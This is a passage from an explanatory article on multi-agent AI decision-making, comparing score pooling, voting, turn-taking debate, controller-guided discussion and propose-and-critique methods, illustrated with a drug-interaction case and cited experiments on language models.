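Chu and Shen tested these predictions on artificial tasks for which they could calculate the exact answer. They mainly used the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters.

In the monitoring task, three agents judge whether a machine is faulty. Each reads a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the result of one shared inspection. The sensors' errors are independent, so the agents' scores should be enough to combine their judgements. Corrected pooling matched the exact probability for all 32 patterns of readings, and its log loss was 0.440, the same as for a model given the sensor values directly. A plain average had a log loss of 0.514. Adding the log-odds without the correction gave 0.560, because this counts the shared inspection three times.

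The compatibility task extends the connector example. One agent knows an order's connector type, required capacity and required temperature rating, and the other knows the product's specifications. Corrected pooling of their scores was right in 44 of 60 cases (73%). When a program passed the specifications to a model instead, the model was right in all 60. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right individual probabilities, so better forecasting would not have closed the gap. Pooling's accuracy was also close to that of always answering "incompatible", which would be right 72% of the time because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible.

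The sensor-parity task varies the reporting loss gradually. Two agents each have a noisy sensor and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the digits match is a further clue to the answer, but neither digit is useful alone. Chu and Shen compared the predicted reporting loss with the observed loss, which is the log loss of corrected pooling minus the log loss of a model that read all the facts.

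| Sensor right | Code clue wrong | Predicted loss (nats) | Observed, larger Qwen | Observed, smaller Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 | 0.244 |
| 70% | 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.338 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.551 |
| 80% | 23% | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.375 |
| 65% | 10% | 0.306 | 0.325 | 0.282 |
| 50% | 9% | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.150 |
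| 50% | 0% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For the larger model, the observed loss was always within 0.020 nats of the prediction. In the rows with sensors at 80%, 65% and 50% and a noisy code clue, a perfect reader of all the facts would have the same log loss, 0.300, but the predicted loss from using scores ranges from 0.074 to 0.393. How the evidence is divided among the agents therefore affects the loss from using scores even when the questions are equally hard.

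The smaller model fits the theory much less well. Its individual probabilities were often wrong, and it also made mistakes when it had all the facts. The table leaves out 19 of its 288 full-information answers because they were invalid. If those answers count as very bad forecasts, pooling the scores does better than giving the model all the facts in six of the nine settings. So when a model is unreliable, pooling can be the better choice even though it discards evidence.

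### Agents can receive the facts and still misuse them

In another task, one agent knows an error code and a second has a manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each code. If the second agent doesn't know the code, it has to send as much of the manual as it can. With messages limited to 64 tokens and manuals of 16 or 64 entries, both Qwen models were right in all 100 cases when the first agent sent the code before the second replied. When a program instead sent manual entries in order until it reached the limit, they were right in 74.

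The advantage of interaction depended on how the program wrote the manual. The whole manual fitted into the 64 tokens when written in hexadecimal, which packs four yes-or-no entries into one character. The larger model then answered all 50 sampled cases correctly from a single message, as it did when the agents exchanged question and reply. A compact message can therefore work as well as a conversation if it holds everything the reader might need.

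The model that receives a message still has to use it correctly. With 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, the larger model received the complete manual in all 25 cases but answered only 22 correctly. When Chu and Shen gave it eight times as much room to reason, it answered all 25 correctly. Conversations can fail too. In 32 of 50 exchanges, Gemma, a smaller model from another family, never passed on the error code.

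In the compatibility task, discussion also did worse than just sending the facts. It got 50 of 60 cases right with the smaller Qwen model and 53 with the larger. In every case it got wrong, the final reader lacked a fact it needed. The instructions limited the first speaker to two facts, although it had three relevant ones and enough space for all of them. This is a fault in this protocol, so the result is weak evidence about discussion in general.

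### Three ways a vote wastes evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analyse the same problem for people who vote. In their example, one voter has evidence A, a second has A and B, and a third has C. A majority vote can waste this evidence in three ways:

- It overcounts widespread evidence. A influences two votes, while B and C influence one each.
- It neglects unequal evidence. The second voter knows more than the others but still has one vote.
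- It neglects complementary evidence. If A and C are conclusive only in combination, no voter can use them, because nobody has both.

All three problems could occur in the drug case. If the kidney agent also had the medicine list, the list would count twice. The pharmacy agent's evidence is much stronger than the kidney agent's, but a vote gives them equal weight. The medicine list and the heart agent's notes are also complementary. Corrected pooling gives stronger evidence more weight and avoids double-counting evidence that all the agents share. But it doesn't correct for evidence that only some of them share, and it can't use what complementary evidence shows only when combined.

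Combining complementary evidence can even reverse a verdict that every agent reached alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann adapt an example in which a group should accept a political candidate only if the candidate is a moderate. One voter has a noisy impression that the candidate is far to the left, and another that the candidate is far to the right, so both vote to reject. Together, the two impressions suggest a moderate, whom the group should accept. Averaging the voters' probabilities that the candidate is an extremist would lead to the same wrong rejection.

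One model treats discussion as sharing and absorbing evidence. Each person mentions each piece of evidence they have with some probability, and each listener absorbs it with some probability. Everyone then votes on the evidence they now have. Discussion can help a group reach the accuracy that all the evidence supports, but not exceed it. With five independent pieces of evidence of a certain quality, for instance, even a perfect reader of all five would be right only 87% of the time. A theorem for this model guarantees that a large group approaches this limit without discussion only if each person has a probability above 0.87 of starting with each piece. With discussion, a starting probability of 0.2 is enough if people absorb 85% of what others mention.

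Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that discussion never worsens the neglect of complementary evidence, provided that people keep what they already know and don't discover new evidence during it. The proof concerns who has the evidence, so it doesn't guarantee that they use it well, which Chu and Shen's models sometimes failed to do.

In simulations, usually with nine voters and five pieces of evidence, they found four situations in which discussion can make the majority less accurate:

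- People start with separate evidence, so their votes are already independent, and discussion makes them depend on the same few facts.
- People mention very little but absorb almost everything they hear, so the few facts that come up dominate.
- Some evidence is much easier to mention than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

In all four, the harm comes from overcounting evidence that has spread too widely. They recommend discussion in which everyone contributes substantially, though not necessarily equally, and no piece of evidence has an advantage.

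Discussion helps specialist agents with separate files if they pass on and absorb nearly everything. Their situation resembles the simulations with separate evidence, where discussion did harm, but that harm depended on agents sharing only part of their evidence. The simulations also left out complementary evidence, which is the main reason for letting the drug agents talk.

### The hidden-profile test

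*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the standard test of whether people pass on what only they know, which psychologists later named the hidden profile. Groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest of each profile was neutral.

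Stasser and Titus let every member of some groups read all the information about the candidates. In other groups, they divided it so that each member saw only two of candidate A's good points but all four bad ones. In one version, each member also saw all of candidate B's good points and only one of the bad ones. B therefore looked best to most members, although the group together had all the facts needed to see that A was better. A vote or an average of the members' first impressions would pick B, so the group could reliably choose A only by exchanging facts.

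Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion made matters worse in the version that favoured B, raising individual support for B from 61% to 75%. Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in another version they split the members' first impressions between B and C. Only 12% of those groups chose A. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

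They explain this with two biases. People tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each member of a group of four mentions any fact they know with a probability of one half, a fact known to all four comes up 94% of the time and a fact known to one comes up 50% of the time. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, later had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. These groups also talked more about shared facts, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Teams of language models also do poorly on hidden profiles.

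### What a formula offers

Score fusion loses nothing by reducing each agent's evidence to one number when the agents' private evidence is independent once the outcome is known, their scores are accurate, and the formula corrects for the information they share. It also loses little when all the agents have read the same file, because they have no private facts to exchange. In other cases, a designer has to weigh the information lost by reporting only a score against the practical advantages of a formula.

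A formula always produces the same output from the same scores, although the agents may report different scores on another run. It is also easy to audit. Anyone with the three drug scores can recompute the average and see that the pharmacy agent contributed 0.27 of the 0.35. Replacing its score with the base rate would lower the average to 0.13, so the decision to withhold the drug depends on that agent alone. Before a hospital uses the formula, a designer can test it on every plausible combination of scores, but nobody can test every plausible conversation between the agents. However, a doctor who wants to know why the pharmacy agent reported 0.80 needs its reasons, which the score doesn't include.

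Fusion also avoids the computing needed for an exchange. In Chu and Shen's task with the manual, sending the code first took the larger model about 12,200 tokens of computing per case, compared with 4,700 for a single message. However, sharing scores doesn't always use the least computing. In the monitoring task, the three sensor readings were shorter than the scores, and one model could read them in a single call, whereas corrected pooling needed four forecasts. Scores save the most when the evidence is long, like a patient's full record, or when one agent can't interpret another's data.

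A score can also be easier to use than a long explanation. Shi and colleagues gave two agents different halves of a maze and had them take turns choosing the next move. Stated probabilities worked no better than moves alone for three of the four models. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the probabilities, and success at least doubled for every model. The two models tested with full responses, including reasoning, solved almost no mazes, although one of them could solve over 85% when it saw the whole maze.

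This comparison gives the scores an advantage, because they had a trained correction and the full responses did not. The correct move was also down or right 97% of the time, and for one model, a simple rule against moving up or left helped about as much as the trained correction. Still, the result shows that adding text to a message does not always help the agent that reads it. To correct its agents' scores in the same way, a hospital would need records of earlier patients, including whether the drug harmed them.

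## What happens when agents discuss in a fixed order?

Unlike score fusion, a discussion can use the line in the heart agent's notes that shows whether the patient still takes the interacting medicine, if the heart agent mentions it and the pharmacy agent reads it.

Suppose the heart agent speaks first, the kidney agent second and the pharmacy agent last. A program adds each message to a transcript that later speakers can read. After the pharmacy agent speaks, the program starts another round in the same order unless the agents agree or have reached a set limit.

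When the heart agent speaks first, nobody has mentioned a dangerous interaction, so it has little reason to bring up a medicine that the patient no longer takes. The pharmacy agent speaks last, so if the discussion ends after one round, nobody answers its warning. If the pharmacy agent spoke first, or if there were a second round, the heart agent could reply with the entry showing that the patient had stopped taking the medicine. When one agent's evidence matters only in light of another's, the speaking order can determine whether a crucial fact comes up.

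### What each speaker sees

Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, describes five layouts that differ in what an agent reads before it writes.

| Layout | What an agent reads |
|---|---|
| Memory | Every earlier message |
| Relay | Only the previous agent's message |
| Report | Only its own exchange with a moderator, who reads everything |
| Debate | The other agents' messages for a set number of turns; a moderator then receives their reasoning and opens the next round |
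| Collective refinement | Nothing at first, then all the other agents' latest answers at once |

The relay layout keeps messages short, but facts can get lost. When the heart agent mentions the stopped medicine, the pharmacy agent learns of it only if the kidney agent repeats it, and the kidney agent has no reason to think it important. In the report layout, the result depends on whether the moderator recognises that the entry answers the pharmacy agent's warning.

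In a fixed-order discussion, only the first speaker gives an opening answer without seeing the other agents' messages, whereas in collective refinement every agent does. Three matching verdicts at the end of the first round are therefore weaker evidence if the agents spoke in turn. However, agents in collective refinement cannot reply to a message until the next round. Kaesberg found that agents did better when each wrote its own first solution than when they all worked on a single draft.

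### How a queue of sensible agents goes wrong

Speaking in turn can waste evidence even when every agent reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows this with a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has private evidence and sees the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them. Suppose each person's evidence is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent.

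The first person follows their own evidence, and the second can work out what that evidence was. If the second person's evidence agrees with it, they make the same decision, but if it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

Now suppose the first two people both adopt. The third person can't be certain that the second had favourable evidence, because the coin may have decided. Even so, the two decisions make the odds 3.05 to 1 that the thing is good. If the third person's own evidence is unfavourable, it multiplies those odds by 3/7, leaving 1.31 to 1, a probability of 57%. The third person should therefore adopt regardless of their own evidence. The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third decision and are in the same position, as is everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, and it can happen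 even when nobody wants to conform and everyone reasons correctly.

The formulas in their paper give a 59.5% probability that a correct cascade has started after two people, and a 19.5% probability that a wrong one has. As the queue grows, these rise to about 75% and 25%. A majority vote among three independent people with equally reliable evidence is right 78% of the time, which is more often than even an endless queue.

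The result depends on later speakers seeing only verdicts. If each person also reveals their evidence, later speakers can use all of it, and enough contrary evidence will eventually change the group's decision. Exact scores can also reveal evidence. In this example, two people with favourable evidence would announce 0.70 and 0.84. A third with unfavourable evidence would announce 0.70, and everyone could infer from the drop that this person's evidence was unfavourable. Agents that give reasons or precise probabilities are therefore less prone to cascades than agents that only say "prescribe" or "withhold".

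Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggest that a group may do better if nobody sees the early decisions until several people have made theirs. Collective refinement does this in its first round. New public evidence also helps, because a cascade rests on very few people's evidence, however many people have joined it. In a queue of 1,000 people whose evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is 81%, rising to 86% if one further piece of evidence becomes public on average, and to 98% with ten. A team of agents might apply this by sharing the results of a database search with every agent.

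Their advice on speaking order is harder to apply. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone copies them and the rest of the evidence goes unused, so it may be better for the least reliable people to start. That would put the pharmacy agent last in the drug case. But the heart agent needs the pharmacy agent's warning to tell which of its own facts matters, which is a reason for the pharmacy agent to go first. The cascade model can't represent this problem because everyone in it has the same kind of evidence. A designer can avoid the choice by collecting independent opening answers and then allowing at least one round of replies.

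### What can taking turns to announce scores achieve?

Agents can take turns announcing probabilities until they agree. The theory of such exchanges starts with *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which proves that if two people start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

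*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people with the same prior always end up agreeing if they take turns announcing their probabilities and there are only finitely many things each might have seen. Each announcement rules out some of what the speaker might have seen, and the listener updates on what remains.

Agents can repeat the same score for several turns and then both move to a different one, unlike in haggling, where each side moves towards the other. In an example from *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), two people announce 1/4 four times between them and then both move to 3/4. The later repetitions carry information because, with certain other evidence, the speaker would have announced 0 or 1 instead. A program that stopped the discussion as soon as two scores matched would have stopped at 1/4.

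Agents can also agree on a verdict that differs from the one their pooled evidence supports. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Somebody tosses it twice. Alice and Bob each see one of the tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each gives a 90% probability that the coin favours heads. When Alice announces her 90%, Bob moves to 94% because she may have seen the other toss, and they agree on 94%. If they had told each other which toss they saw, they would have known whether the right answer was 90% or 99%. Corrected Bayesian pooling has the same problem with a shared medicine list, and the scores alone don't solve it.

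Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such cases are mathematically rare. If the probabilities involved are chosen at random, the exchange reaches the pooled verdict in one step with probability 1, because an exact score nearly always identifies the evidence behind it. The LessWrong review gives the example of two slightly uneven dice. Someone who has rolled a six puts the chance of a match at 17.0%, and someone who has rolled the least likely number puts it at 16.4%, so anyone who hears the score can work out the roll.

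This gives little reassurance about language models. An agent that rounds to the nearest 5% would report 15% for every roll. The listener would also need to know which score each possible piece of evidence would produce. *Accounting for noise in the microfoundations of information aggregation* (Linardi, 2017) shows that even with ideal reasoning, the announcements do not always end up closer to the pooled verdict than the prior was.

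Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy if the two people's pieces of evidence are substitutes and remain so whatever the conversation has revealed. Two people who nearly agree are then close to the pooled verdict, however little they have said. The theorem holds for squared error and for measures related to log loss. The choice of measure matters for rare dangers, because estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 billion are almost the same by squared error but very different by a logarithmic measure.

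The drug case does not meet this condition, because the heart agent's entry and the medicine list are complements. The three agents could therefore agree and still be inaccurate. Taking turns could still help. An ideal heart agent that heard 0.80 would infer that the list contains a dangerous interaction, connect it with the medicine the patient has stopped, and announce a low score. That is a lot to infer from one number, and the pharmacy agent could achieve the same result by naming the medicine.

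### Do language models follow earlier speakers?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, compared fixed-order and simultaneous discussion in more than 30,000 debates. They took 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit community in which people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was to blame, in pairs or all together. About half of the debates drew only on these three models, and the rest included open-weight ones. The models chose from five verdicts, including that nobody was at fault and that more information was needed. They were told to change their verdicts if necessary, but not merely to reach consensus. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

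When pairs of models debated simultaneously, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict. Against Gemini, it revised its opening verdict in 6 of 1,000 dilemmas, while Gemini revised its own in 412. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became highly responsive to the other model. Nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement after one round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, compared with about 40% in the reverse order.

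Sachdeva and van Nuenen then fitted a statistical model to separate these tendencies, controlling for each AI model's usual preferences and for the dilemma. The odds ratios in the table are the factors by which an AI model's odds of choosing a verdict are multiplied if it gave that verdict in the previous round, or for each time another speaker has already given it in the current round.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
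|---|---|---|---|
| Opening verdicts changed, simultaneous debates | 0.6–3.1% | 28.2–34.1% | 33.3–41.2% |
| Odds ratio: own previous verdict | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Odds ratio: verdict heard in the same round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 has the highest odds ratios both for repeating itself and for following others. These results would fit together if the model keeps its first verdict but is easily influenced before giving it. In a simultaneous debate, it gives that verdict before receiving any others, whereas in a fixed-order debate every speaker except the first receives another verdict beforehand.

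Not every model follows earlier speakers. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66% of dilemmas when neither had seen the other's verdict, but on only 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. This suggests that Claude sometimes moved away from a verdict it had just read. The pattern was clearer for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose odds of giving a verdict roughly halved each time it heard that verdict in the current round. A designer therefore can't predict the effect of speaking order without testing the particular models.

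The order also changed the outcomes. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude spoke last in three-way debates, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards clearing the person who asked. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Since the dilemmas have no agreed answers, the study can't show whether either order led to better verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each experiment only once, with models that newer ones have since replaced.

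Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tested speaking in turn on questions with known answers. They used two versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and every team had three agents and three rounds. In mathematics, agents that spoke in turn without assigned roles got 33% of problems right with one version and 35% with the other. With roles, they got 59% and 60%. Teams that used simultaneous refinement got about 77% and 63%. The differences were smaller on general questions and on code, and with one version, agents with roles did slightly better on code when they spoke in turn. The simultaneous teams also finished with a vote or a consensus rule, which may explain some of their advantage.

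Chun and Ahmed then hid parts of the messages from later speakers. When agents spoke in turn, hiding the stated answers raised accuracy in mathematics by 11 to 18 percentage points. For agents with roles, hiding the reasoning lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 points. This fits the cascade model, in which sharing verdicts suppresses later evidence and sharing reasons preserves it. But in one version without roles, hiding the reasoning also raised accuracy by 18 points, so agents without roles may have done better because they had less to read. Some of the other results can't be right as printed, because one reported gain would take accuracy above 100%. The comparison between whole protocols is therefore safer evidence.

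Discussing in a fixed order evidently doesn't make agents examine what they read. Agents without roles checked the reasoning or answer in at most 1.2% of their messages, compared with 16–26% for agents with roles.

### Choosing the next speaker during the discussion

A program can instead choose who speaks next and what to ask them based on what the agents have said so far. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks in which agents have to combine private clues.

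After every message, each agent reports a probability for each possible answer. The system uses these reports and the transcript to measure the group's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the discussion, and whether the latest message added a useful fact or repeated old ones. It also checks whether the agents have become confident without much new evidence. A controller then chooses one of four requests:

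- Challenge the leading answer, if confidence is high but recent evidence is weak.
- Explain a disagreement, if the agents' probabilities differ widely.
- Provide a new fact, if the discussion has become repetitive.
- Otherwise, invite an agent that has said little to share what it knows.

A separate rule sends the first two requests to the agent that disagrees most with the group and the other two to the agent that has spoken least. The controller allows a final vote only once a minimum number of rounds has passed, one answer has strong support, and disagreement is low.

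This controller follows fixed, hand-written thresholds and performed best of the four that Babu and colleagues tested. Its accuracy averaged 0.83 over 12 open-weight models, compared with 0.26 for discussion in a fixed order. Controllers that used a language model to choose the request averaged 0.80, and a small trained network averaged 0.77. The result depended heavily on which model the agents used. With the hand-written rules, the smallest model reached 0.29, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task.

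Agents that received all the clues but didn't discuss them averaged 0.70 on the same tasks, so having the facts was not enough. Babu and colleagues suggest that introducing evidence in stages helps models combine it.

The gap between 0.26 and 0.83 probably exaggerates the benefit of control. Babu and colleagues took the fixed-order results from the original HiddenBench paper instead of running that protocol themselves, so prompts and computing may have differed. Their full system also tries out alternative requests before committing to one, which adds many model calls. But the hand-written rules averaged 0.82 on the same 12 models without that step, so it can't explain much of the gain. On travel-planning tasks that Babu and colleagues generated, fixed-order discussion scored 0.50, the hand-written rules 0.65, and the best controller, a language model that could also call the final vote,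 0.67.

They also removed each request in turn to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell most without the invitation to agents that had said little, and it fell substantially without the request for new facts. Removing the challenge to the leading answer had a modest effect. Removing the request to explain disagreements had the smallest effect, and accuracy sometimes rose slightly without it.

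## How does propose-and-critique discussion work?

In a fixed-order discussion, agents can check one another's reasoning, but they often don't. Propose-and-critique discussion makes the check a required step. A typical version works like this:

1. Each agent judges the case alone and records its score and reasons.
2. One agent proposes a judgement and gives the evidence and reasoning behind it.
3. The other agents look for faults. Each critique must name a specific fault and give evidence for it. An agent that finds none says so.
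4. The proposer answers each critique. It either revises the judgement and states what changed, or explains why the critique fails.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nobody has a new objection or the discussion reaches a set number of rounds.
6. The proposer's last version becomes the final judgement, or a judge or a formula produces one from all the agents' closing positions.

The agents judge independently in step 1 so that the proposal doesn't influence their first opinions. A designer can also check later whether critique improved on these judgements.

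### An exchange about the drug

In the version of the drug case where the patient stopped the interacting medicine last month, the pharmacy agent makes the proposal because its score is furthest from the base rate. It puts the risk of harm at 0.80 because the medicine list includes a medicine that interacts dangerously with the new drug.

The heart agent looks up that medicine in its own file and objects that, according to the cardiology notes, the patient stopped taking it last month. The kidney agent adds that reduced kidney function can slow how quickly the body clears a medicine, so some of it may still be there.

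The pharmacy agent compares the dates and finds that the list is older than the notes. It tells the kidney agent that this medicine would leave the body within a week, even with the patient's reduced kidney function. It then withdraws its warning and, because nothing else on the list raises the risk, lowers its score from 0.80 to the base rate of 0.15.

Corrected Bayesian pooling of the three scores now gives 0.10 instead of 0.72, and the doctor prescribes the drug. If the patient were still taking the medicine, the heart agent would find no such entry in its notes, and the estimate would stay at 0.72.

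By naming the medicine behind the warning, the proposal gave the heart agent a reason to mention the entry in its notes.

A critique can also correct other kinds of fault:

- **A broken inference.** The pharmacy agent may have taken 0.80 from a study in which 80% of patients on both drugs had abnormal blood tests. A critic could point out that an abnormal test is not the same as harm.
- **A double-counted source.** If the kidney agent also had the medicine list, the two agents' reasons would show that both warnings came from the same entry.
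- **A misread question.** The heart agent may have estimated the risk of heart damage instead of the risk of any harm.

A critic needs separate evidence to supply a missing fact. It can find the other faults by reading the proposal carefully, so a copy of the proposer's model might find them too.

### Seeing other answers is not the same as criticising them

Many systems that researchers call multi-agent debate do not instruct agents to critique each other's answers. The standard debate prompt in *UMAS* (2026) gives each agent the others' responses, with instructions to use them "carefully as additional advice" and provide an updated answer. An agent can follow these instructions by copying whichever answer looks most convincing.

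*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found two problems with this kind of debate. Agents gave up right answers for wrong ones that others stated confidently, at an average rate above 28% in smaller models. They also favoured longer explanations, whether or not the logic was sound.

In their alternative, each agent looks for errors in its own reasoning, criticises the reasoning of exactly two others, and then updates its answer. An agent that changes its answer must add at least one reasoning step that no agent has used before. The pharmacy agent would meet this condition by comparing the dates of the list and the notes. The rule makes copying harder, but it could also stop an agent from adopting a good argument that another agent has already stated in full.

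Both approaches go back to 2023. Srivastava and colleagues credit Yilun Du and colleagues with first showing that debate between models can improve accuracy in mathematics and factual questions without further training. In that design, agents revise their answers after reading one another's. Tian Liang and colleagues were concerned that a model tends to keep an answer once it is confident in it, right or wrong, so they assigned agents to opposing sides and had a judge decide. ChatEval, also from 2023, gave its agents different roles, such as critic or member of the general public.

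### Are faults easier to find than right answers?

Critique is most useful when finding a fault is easier than producing a right answer. In the drug case, one line in the notes can refute the warning, while a good estimate of the risk requires all three files. But if the proposer bases an estimate of 0.35 on a general impression of the patient, a critic who thinks the risk is 0.25 has nothing specific to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that research on self-correction usually assumes models are better at checking answers than at producing them. It also cites evidence that this assumption is fragile when the checker makes mistakes, and that for some tasks models are better at producing answers than at checking them.

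Models have become much better at locating errors. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, asked models to find the first wrong step in worked solutions to five kinds of problem. Depending on the kind of problem, GPT-4 succeeded in 17% to 62% of cases, and OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, in 64% to 92%.

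AI critics still miss many errors in long documents. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model again found no more errors, but adding a different system found some. All seven errors that no system found were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The outdated medicine list also leaves something out, and a critic with no other file would probably miss it.

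Tools and documents help critics most when the model can't judge a claim from memory. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. In astrophysics, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of the errors in claims about those papers, while no other system found more than 27%. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers on its own and 91% when it could write and run code.

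Because planted errors may differ from the ones people make, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 real errors from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them in a single attempt, and a longer review process found 89.7%.

A critic's false alarms matter as much as its misses. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), language models tended to report errors that weren't there. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the opposite problem on very hard mathematics, where weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

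A better proposer also makes the critic's job harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, that other models can easily catch. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for the stronger DeepSeek model. The rest included errors in logic or in setting up the problem, which are harder to correct.

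### When does critique repair more than it spoils?

Suppose a share *p* of first judgements is right. Critique repairs a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. The share that is right afterwards is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*,

so accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*.

Take *f* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05. If 800 of 1,000 first judgements are right, critique repairs 60 and spoils 40, so accuracy rises by 0.020. If 900 are right, it repairs 30 and spoils 45, and accuracy falls by 0.015. The change is zero at

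*p* = *f*/(*f* + *b*),

which is about 0.86 here. Below that accuracy the critic helps, and above it the same critic does harm.

Several experiments have measured both rates. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) compares the majority answers of three copies of GLM-4.6 before and after they debated 200 multiple-choice questions. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) tests a model on 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then after it has read another model's solutions. *HCP-MAD* (2026) compares its own debate method with an existing one on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table also gives the break-even accuracy calculated from each pair of rates.

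| Arrangement | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right afterwards | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 copies debate | 76.0% | 10.4% | 3.9% | 75.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 reads Mistral's solutions | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 67.4% | 59% |
| Mistral reads Llama 3.2's solutions | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 85.2% | 93% |
| Existing debate method, MMLU | 81.7% | 33.3% | 18.2% | 72.9% | 65% |
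| *HCP-MAD*, MMLU | 81.1% | 33.7% | 1.4% | 86.3% | 96% |

The two methods tested on MMLU corrected about the same share of wrong answers, so almost all of the difference between them came from how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. The results for Llama and Mistral show that these rates depend on the whole setup, including whose work a model reads. Reitich didn't ask either model for a critique, and the GLM-4.6 agents followed a standard debate procedure, so these figures illustrate how corrections and new errors offset each other but don't measure how well critique performs.

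How often agents change their answers is a poor guide to whether the changes are good. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate during debate (71% and 73%), but debate spoiled 8.5% of Llama's correct majorities and only 2.2% of Sonnet's. When another model, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned for longer, the repair rate fell from 16% to 12% and the spoil rate fell from 3.1% to 2.2%.

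*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two parts. A system repairs a wrong answer by detecting the error and then fixing it, and spoils a right answer by raising a false alarm and then replacing the answer with a wrong one. If a critic detects 60% of wrong answers and the proposer fixes half of those, *f* is 0.30. If the critic objects to 10% of right answers and the proposer replaces half of those with wrong ones, *b* is 0.05. Better detection therefore helps little if the proposer can't find the right answer after the critic detects an error.

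More rounds don't remove the limit. If *f* and *b* stay constant, accuracy moves towards *f*/(*f* + *b*) whatever its starting point. With the rates above, each round closes 35% of the gap to 0.86, so a team that starts at 0.80 improves and one that starts at 0.90 gets worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this pattern closely matched models' accuracy over five rounds of revising their own answers. The pattern may fit discussion less well, because agents can remember earlier objections and the errors that survive the first round are probably harder to find.

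A system can also limit the damage by allowing revision only when the proposer's confidence is low. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives the condition for this to help. With *p* = 0.90 and the same *f* and *b*, the confidence threshold must send wrong answers to revision at more than 1.5 times the rate of right ones. If it sends 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, accuracy rises by 0.009 instead of falling by 0.015.

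### The same balance for scores

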